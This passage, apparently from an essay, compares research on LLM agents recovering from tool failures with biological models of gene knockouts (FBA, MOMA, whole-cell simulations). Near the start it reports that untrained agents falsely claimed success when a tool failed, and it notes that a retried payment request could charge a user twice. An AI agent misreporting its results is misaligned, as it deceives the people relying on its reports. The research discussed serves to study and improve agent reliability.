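*Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes cases where an agent should try again, switch to another tool or stop. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks with frequent tool failures, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. Part of the problem was missing information. When they gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, notes on alternative tools, rules for recovery and how often past failures had been recoverable, its success rate on customer-service tasks with failing tools rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining. Reinforcement learning raised it to 26.4% without the notes and 40.8% with them.

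Training agents on tool failures can change how a forecaster should expect them to behave. *PALADIN* (2025) describes agents without such training that falsely reported success or got stuck when a tool failed. Kraishan reports that PALADIN's training method raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86%. Using a larger model trained only with working tools may improve recovery much less. Zhu and colleagues compared six open models and found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in ordinary success but only 4.88 points in recovery.

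The position of an error message can matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models in deterministic software, so any difference in the next action came from how they presented the error. When they left a temporary error in the tool's reply, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. They then added a new user message with a note about the failure and advice on what to do. On Zhu and colleagues' tasks, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones.

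The added advice explains some of that gain, but the next action could also change when only the advice's place in the conversation changed. A forecast from the agent's goal and information would miss this unless the forecaster also knew that the model gives more weight to text in the user's turn. Woo and colleagues found that the best position varied between models, so a forecaster would have to test each one. They also warn that trying again is not always safe. If a payment request times out after the payment has gone through, an agent that repeats the request could pay twice.

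## Cells with deleted genes: assuming growth or simulating the machinery

A cell that loses a gene may have another way to make what it needs, just as an agent that loses a tool can sometimes finish its task another way. Biologists have studied such losses for decades using knockouts, which are cells with a deleted or disabled gene. Many genes carry the instructions for an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, so deleting the gene usually stops the reaction. The cell may then die, grow slowly or carry on as before. To predict which, biologists can assume the cell's reactions will run in whatever way gives the most growth, or they can simulate its molecules.

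### Growth within the limits of chemistry

Flux balance analysis (FBA) predicts a cell's reaction rates by assuming that the cell maximises growth within chemical limits. Segrè, Vitkup and Church (2002) applied FBA to the bacterium *E. coli* in *Analysis of optimality in natural and perturbed metabolic networks*, using a list of 436 substances and 720 reaction rates.

The main limit is that the cell must make each substance as fast as it uses it. For every substance i,

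sum over all reactions j of (S_ij × v_j) = 0

where v_j is the rate of reaction j, and S_ij is the number of molecules of i that the reaction makes, or uses up if the number is negative. If one reaction makes 5 units of a substance per hour and two others consume it, their rates have to add up to 5. This is a reasonable approximation because the amounts of these substances settle within seconds, while a cell takes minutes to change the activity of its genes. Further limits cap the uptake of food and stop some reactions from running backwards.

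Many combinations of rates satisfy these limits. To choose one, the modeller adds a reaction that represents growth and consumes building materials in the proportions found in real cells. An algorithm then finds the combination that makes this reaction run fastest. For a knockout, the modeller sets the rate of the missing reaction to zero and runs the algorithm again.

FBA therefore combines the two kinds of model. Its list of reactions is mechanistic knowledge, but its reaction rates come from assuming that the cell pursues a goal with perfect competence. It doesn't describe how the cell arrives at those rates. The justification for the assumption is that bacteria that grew poorly left fewer descendants, so the surviving ones should be close to the optimum.

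### Staying close to the old rates

That justification is weaker for a knockout newly made in a laboratory. Segrè and colleagues argued that such a cell probably has no mechanism for adjusting its reactions directly to the new optimum. They proposed minimization of metabolic adjustment (MOMA), which keeps the chemical limits but assumes that the knockout's reaction rates stay as close as possible to the healthy cell's. MOMA measures closeness by squaring the change in each rate and adding the squares.

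Suppose a cell can take up at most 10 units of food per hour. Its main route turns each unit of food into 1 unit of growth, and a spare route turns each unit into 0.6. The healthy cell sends all its food down the main route and grows by 10 units per hour. If a deletion blocks the main route, FBA predicts that the cell will send all its food down the spare route and grow by 6 units per hour.

For MOMA, let b be the rate of the spare route. Uptake is then also b, and growth is 0.6b. The total squared change in uptake, the main route, the spare route and growth is

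(b − 10)² + (0 − 10)² + (b − 0)² + (0.6b − 10)²

which is smallest when b = 16/2.36 ≈ 6.8. Growth is then about 4.1.

| | Healthy cell | Knockout, FBA | Knockout, MOMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food uptake | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Main route | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare route | 0 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Growth | 10 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Total squared change | 0 | 216 | 192 |

MOMA predicts that the cell will leave about a third of the available food unused, because using it all would require a larger change in the spare route. The exact figure depends on how the modeller lists the reactions. If the spare route consists of three reactions in a row, its change counts three times, and MOMA's growth forecast falls to 2.2, while FBA's stays at 6.

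MOMA doesn't explain how a cell would hold its rates steady, so it isn't a full mechanistic model. It also usually depends indirectly on the goal of growth, because researchers who lack measurements of the healthy cell's rates calculate them with FBA. In effect, MOMA assumes that maximising growth explains how the healthy cell works but not how it responds to a fault.

### Tests on real knockouts

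Segrè and colleagues compared the two methods on 47 knockouts in E. coli's central metabolism. For 26 of them, the forecasts were within 5% of each other. Some of the largest differences were for deletions of fba, tpiA and pfk, genes that E. coli needs to grow on glucose. MOMA correctly predicted that these cells wouldn't grow, while FBA predicted that they would. For tpiA, the FBA solution relied on sending much more food through an alternative pathway. In the MOMA solution, that pathway didn't speed up, and production of serine, an essential building material, fell to zero.

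They also compared the forecasts with reaction rates measured in a knockout that lacked the enzyme pyruvate kinase. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, then between predicted and measured changes from the healthy cell.

| What limited growth | Rates, FBA | Rates, MOMA | Changes, FBA | Changes, MOMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose, at a low level | −0.06 | 0.56 | −0.36 | 0.48 |
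| Glucose, at a higher level | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Nitrogen | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

For the healthy cell, FBA's correlations were between 0.78 and 0.97, so the assumption of maximal growth worked well before the deletion. The changes in the rates are a fairer test than the rates themselves, because a forecaster could often get a high correlation with the rates by repeating the healthy cell's rates. MOMA predicted the changes better in all three conditions. FBA's higher correlation with the rates under nitrogen limitation could be due to chance.

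The difference between the methods is small when averaged over many knockouts. *An objective function exploiting suboptimal solutions in metabolic networks* (Wintermute, Lieberman and Silver, 2013) tested 795 E. coli deletions and found that FBA correctly predicted whether a deletion was lethal in 88% of cases and MOMA in 87%. Many deletions either block something every growing cell needs or remove a reaction the cell wasn't using, and both methods give the same answer in those cases.

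Wintermute and colleagues examined 41 knockouts for which the methods disagreed. With healthy growth set to 1, FBA overestimated growth by 0.48 on average, and MOMA underestimated it by 0.13. These cells grew far less than their chemistry allowed, but slightly more than they would have if they had stayed as close as possible to their old rates. MOMA was no better than FBA at ranking the knockouts by growth (correlations of 0.42 and 0.45). Wintermute and colleagues' own method raised the correlation to 0.63. It assumes that a knockout stays close to any state that would give at least 90% of maximal growth, instead of one particular state. For the invented cell, it predicts growth of about 4.6.

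### When the list of reactions is wrong

In *Model-driven analysis of experimentally determined growth phenotypes for 465 yeast gene deletion mutants*, Snitkin, Dudley and colleagues (2008) grew 465 yeast knockouts in 16 conditions, such as different foods or a lack of oxygen. One model's forecasts agreed with the first measurements 94% of the time. But always predicting survival would be right about 80% of the time, because in data of this kind, knockouts that survive are about four times as common as those that don't.

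A harder test is to find the genes that yeast needs in a particular condition but not when it has plenty of glucose. Three yeast models identified 70–85% of these genes by assuming maximal growth, and using MOMA added six more on average.

MOMA had its greatest advantage when yeast had to live on glycerol, finding nine more essential genes in one model and ten more in another. When Snitkin and colleagues examined the predicted reaction rates in one of the models, they found that FBA had predicted growth in the knockouts by using a reaction that doesn't happen in this species. The model had the wrong chemistry for an enzyme called Ura1. Once they removed the reaction, FBA also predicted that the knockouts wouldn't grow. MOMA had been right only because it avoids large changes, so it made little use of the reaction. Its advantage in that model was therefore not evidence that damaged yeast fails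 to reach the best state available to it.

The same risk applies to any goal-level model that assumes the system takes the best available action. If the forecaster wrongly includes an action that would serve the goal very well, the model will predict that action. Knowing more about the mechanism can prevent some of these errors. For example, *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that using energy calculations to decide which reactions can run backwards raised the accuracy of a model of another bacterium from 89.7% to 93.1%.

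The predictions also depend on how a model defines growth. One of the three yeast models required a growing cell to make 12 extra substances, including ubiquinol, which yeast uses for respiration. It correctly predicted that knockouts unable to make ubiquinol would die on foods that yeast has to respire, but wrongly predicted that they would also die on foods that yeast can ferment. This model identified more essential genes than the other two, but it also mislabeled more nonessential genes as essential.

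Some of the model's apparent errors were errors in the experiments. Snitkin and colleagues rechecked 77 of the 87 knockouts whose growth had disagreed with the forecasts in at least one condition. Twelve lacked the intended deletion, and in three others the deletion hadn't caused the observed growth pattern.

### Whether evolution restores the optimum

If a new knockout grows poorly because it hasn't had time to evolve, its descendants' growth should gradually approach the FBA forecast. In the invented example, growth would start near 4.1 and rise towards 6.

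Early experiments supported this. In *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution to achieve in silico predicted optimal growth* (Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson, 2002), normal E. coli adapted to different foods for hundreds of generations, and the results fitted the predictions for five of six foods. *Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (Fong and Palsson, 2004) reports the same kind of experiment with knockouts. The knockouts' growth rates rose by 87% on average, and the model correctly predicted the final rate for 39 of 50 strains.

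In *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (2013), Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues examined whether the reactions inside evolved cells had also moved towards the optimum. Their data included two populations of each of three knockouts, all evolved on glucose for 600–800 generations. From the measured reaction rates, they calculated how much growth per unit of food each population could achieve, as a share of the theoretical maximum, and how far its pattern of rates was from the nearest optimal pattern.

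| Deleted gene | Share of maximal growth per unit of food | Distance from the optimal pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pgi | Fell | Fell |
| tpi | Fell | Rose |
| ppc | Rose | Rose |

None of the three knockouts improved on both measures, but their growth rates rose by an average of 172%, mainly because they took up glucose faster. FBA can't predict the faster uptake, because it takes the uptake rate as an input and calculates the maximum growth possible at that rate.

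The two findings are therefore compatible. If a population doubles its uptake while its efficiency falls from 98% to 96% of the maximum, its growth rate rises by 96%. A forecaster who knew the new uptake and assumed maximal efficiency would predict the final growth rate to within about 4%, but would be wrong to think evolution had made the cells more efficient.

In these experiments, selection favoured cells that grew fast, while FBA in its usual form assumes that cells get as much growth as possible from each unit of food. If uptake can't change, the same reaction rates achieve both goals, much as the same moves achieved both "reach the coin" and "move right" in CoinRun's training levels. When cells can take up more food, the fastest growth may require different reaction rates from the most efficient growth.

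Harcombe and colleagues found that whether a population became more efficient depended mostly on how efficient it was at the start. They also analysed seven populations that had evolved on lactate, a poor food for E. coli, and ten that had lived on glucose for 50,000 generations. The lactate populations started at about 80% of maximal efficiency and the ppc knockouts at about 90%, and all nine became more efficient. Of the 14 populations that started at 95% or more, 13 became less efficient.

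Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, since a population that starts at 98% has little room to improve and almost any change will lower its efficiency. Some of the declines were also very small, averaging only 0.8% after the 50,000 generations on glucose. A forecaster can reasonably expect a strain far from the optimum to evolve towards it, but not a strain already close to reach it.

### Simulating a whole cell

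*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes the first simulation to include every gene of known function in an organism. The organism is *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasitic bacterium with only 525 genes. The model splits the cell's workings into 28 processes, such as copying DNA, making proteins and dividing. Each process has its own submodel, which uses whatever mathematics suits it.

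The submodels share 16 variables that together describe the cell, including its shape and the number of molecules of each kind. At the start of each simulated second, the program divides the available molecules among the submodels. Each submodel then runs on its own, using the values from the previous second, and the program updates the variables with the results. This repeats thousands of times until the cell divides or the simulation reaches its time limit. If metabolism slows, for example, the protein submodel has less energy in later seconds, so the cell makes fewer of the enzymes that metabolism depends on.

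To simulate a knockout, Karr and colleagues removed the gene at the start and let the program run. This can show when and how a cell fails, which FBA can't. Without certain metabolic genes, the simulated cell couldn't make any of its main components. Other knockouts grew almost normally at first, then slowed as they ran short of proteins. In some of these, a protein took more than one generation to fall to a lethal level. Still others grew at a normal rate but couldn't complete the cell cycle.

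Even this simulation isn't purely mechanistic, because its metabolism submodel uses FBA. Researchers who had earlier tried to simulate cells with equations for every reaction had struggled to obtain the necessary numbers. Karr and colleagues still needed more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications, and many of the values came from other organisms.

In 79% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether M. genitalium needs a gene. According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, a 2021 review, 382 of the 525 genes are essential, so calling every gene essential would be correct for 73% of them. The share of essential genes may be different among the 401 in the simulation, but 79% is probably a modest improvement on this simple rule.

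Most deletions are survivable in E. coli but lethal in M. genitalium, so the two tests aren't equally hard. FBA's higher score, 88% for E. coli against this 79%, therefore doesn't show that assuming a goal works better. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same knockouts of the same species.

The simulation also takes far longer to run. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, which describes a competition to identify unknown values in the model, reports that one run takes about a day on a single processor core. In 2002, Segrè and colleagues could calculate an FBA or MOMA forecast in about two seconds on a desktop computer.

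### What the errors taught

Karr and colleagues measured the growth of 12 real knockouts and found that about two thirds of the simulation's forecasts were consistent with the results. They then investigated some of the mismatches.

The simulation predicted that deleting the gene lpdA would be lethal, but the real knockout survived with severely reduced growth. Another enzyme was probably doing the missing enzyme's job, though poorly. The researchers searched the genome and found that the gene nox closely resembled lpdA. The nox enzyme was already known to carry out a related reaction, and it would need only about 5% of its maximum capacity to account for the observed growth.

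Two other knockouts, of thyA and deoD, grew at different rates than predicted. In each case, another enzyme could take over part of the lost function, and the simulation used a speed for that enzyme measured in a distantly related species. Only a narrow range of speeds would match the growth of both the healthy cell and the knockout. A match is weak evidence when the speeds were adjusted to produce it, but the new speeds were also close to measurements from more closely related species. In *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues later compared simulated and measured growth for all the viable single-gene knockouts. They used the mismatches to predict the speeds of specific enzymes, then confirmed the predictions in experiments.

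### Chance and combined deletions

The simulation includes random events, such as when a protein binds to DNA, so two runs of the same knockout can end differently. Rees-Garbutt, Chalkley and colleagues (2020), in *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models*, simulated deleting each of 359 protein-coding genes, one at a time, with ten runs per gene. For 318 genes, all ten runs had the same outcome. For the other 41, the cell divided in some runs but not others, and the researchers classified the gene by the more common result. Their classifications agreed with those of Karr and colleagues for 97% of genes. This shows that the simulation gives repeatable results, but it doesn't show that those results match real cells.

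For those 41 genes, a probability is a better forecast than a yes or no. Suppose a knockout divides in six runs out of ten. The true probability of division could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but if it were 60% in every generation, a hundred cells would produce about 120 daughter cells, and the population would keep growing even though many individual cells failed to divide. An experimenter who watched the whole population would call the gene non-essential, while one who watched a single cell might easily call it essential.

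Adding up the forecasts for single deletions can also give the wrong forecast for a combined deletion. In the invented cell, FBA predicts that deleting the spare route alone doesn't affect growth and that deleting the main route alone reduces it by 4 units, but that deleting both eliminates all 10. Biologists call this synthetic lethality. Similarly, removing a language model's name movers together with their backups did more damage than expected from the separate removals.

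Rees-Garbutt and colleagues used an algorithm to search for large sets of genes that the simulated cell could do without. With 145 genes missing, it still divided in 89% of runs, compared with 99% for the undamaged cell. With 165 missing, it divided in only 18%. Restoring one gene that helps the cell obtain energy raised this to 33%. These results are meant to be tested in experiments, and real cells might behave differently.

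### The minimal cell

The newest whole-cell simulations model JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 493 genes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulate its full cell cycle of about 100 minutes, including metabolism, growth, DNA replication and division. Unlike the 2012 simulation, theirs gives molecules positions in three-dimensional space.

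This simulation reproduces a healthy cell's life cycle, which is a major technical achievement, but it wasn't tested on knockouts, so the result doesn't show that it would correctly predict the effects of a missing gene. Simon's point about bridges applies here too, since normal operation reveals little about the parts that matter only under strain.

A fair test on knockouts would also have to use evidence that didn't help build the model. *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* (Gilbert, Thornburg and colleagues, 2023) lists measurements of which genes are essential among the data that helped define the simulated cell. The paper's model of the chromosome also shows how a simulation of normal growth can miss the effect of a deletion. Experiments had found that JCVI-syn3A needs the gene for the protein HU. But the cell contains so few copies of HU that the researchers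 didn't expect it to affect the chromosome's overall shape, so they left it out. That is a sensible simplification for a healthy cell, but deleting the HU gene would change nothing in their model.

### How far cells resemble networks

Researchers know far more about the parts of a neural network than about the parts of a cell. They can read every weight and run a damaged copy, whereas 124 of M. genitalium's genes had no known function and were left out of the simulation. When a simulated knockout behaves differently from the real one, the cause may be an undiscovered enzyme or a mistaken reaction speed, as it was for lpdA and thyA. A mismatch between a damaged network and its exact copy probably means that researchers got the fault or the running conditions wrong, so they learn nothing new about how the healthy network works.

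A full simulation of either system doesn't provide a short explanation of its behaviour. The M. genitalium simulation has nearly 3,000 pages of code, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, a 2023 review. Landon, Chalkley and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Metabolic Flux Behaviour in Whole-Cell Model Output*, found its output so hard to interpret that they trained neural networks to help. Their data came from 3,411 simulated knockouts and took up about 700 gigabytes, and they used one network per reaction to judge whether that reaction was behaving abnormally. FBA does offer a short explanation. In the invented cell, growth falls from 10 to 6 because the main route is gone and the spare one yields less. Such an explanation is easy to check, but it may be false, as it was for yeast on glycerol.

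FBA works as well as it does largely because a cell can't create matter. If a knockout can't make serine or obtain it from its surroundings, it can't grow. A forecaster can use such limits to rule out most combinations of reaction rates before making any assumption about growth. Nothing similar limits the numbers inside a neural network. An attention head can write any value the number format allows, and later layers don't have to balance it against anything. A forecaster who assumes that a damaged network still pursues its goal therefore has far fewer constraints to use in working out what the network can still do.

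The goal is also clearer for bacteria in a flask than for a trained network. Researchers know that selection there favours fast growth, and they can measure the growth rate, although some forecasts went wrong because they assumed efficiency instead of speed. A trained network's goal can be ambiguous, as it was in CoinRun.

Cells and networks also recover differently. A living knockout can change the activity of its genes within minutes, and its descendants can evolve over hundreds of generations. A network's weights stay the same after a fault unless someone retrains it, and self-repair after ablation happens within a single calculation. Although the weights in the undamaged parts of a network stay exactly as they were, a single bit flip can enormously change the values that those parts compute. MOMA's assumption therefore seems more suitable for networks than for cells only when it is applied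 to the weights.

Gene deletion is also a narrow kind of fault. It resembles an ablation, but it is a poor model for a corrupted weight or a tool that returns plausible false data. The closest biological equivalents would be an enzyme that makes the wrong product or a sensor that signals food when there is none. Success at predicting the effects of gene deletions is little evidence that either method would predict the effects of these other faults.
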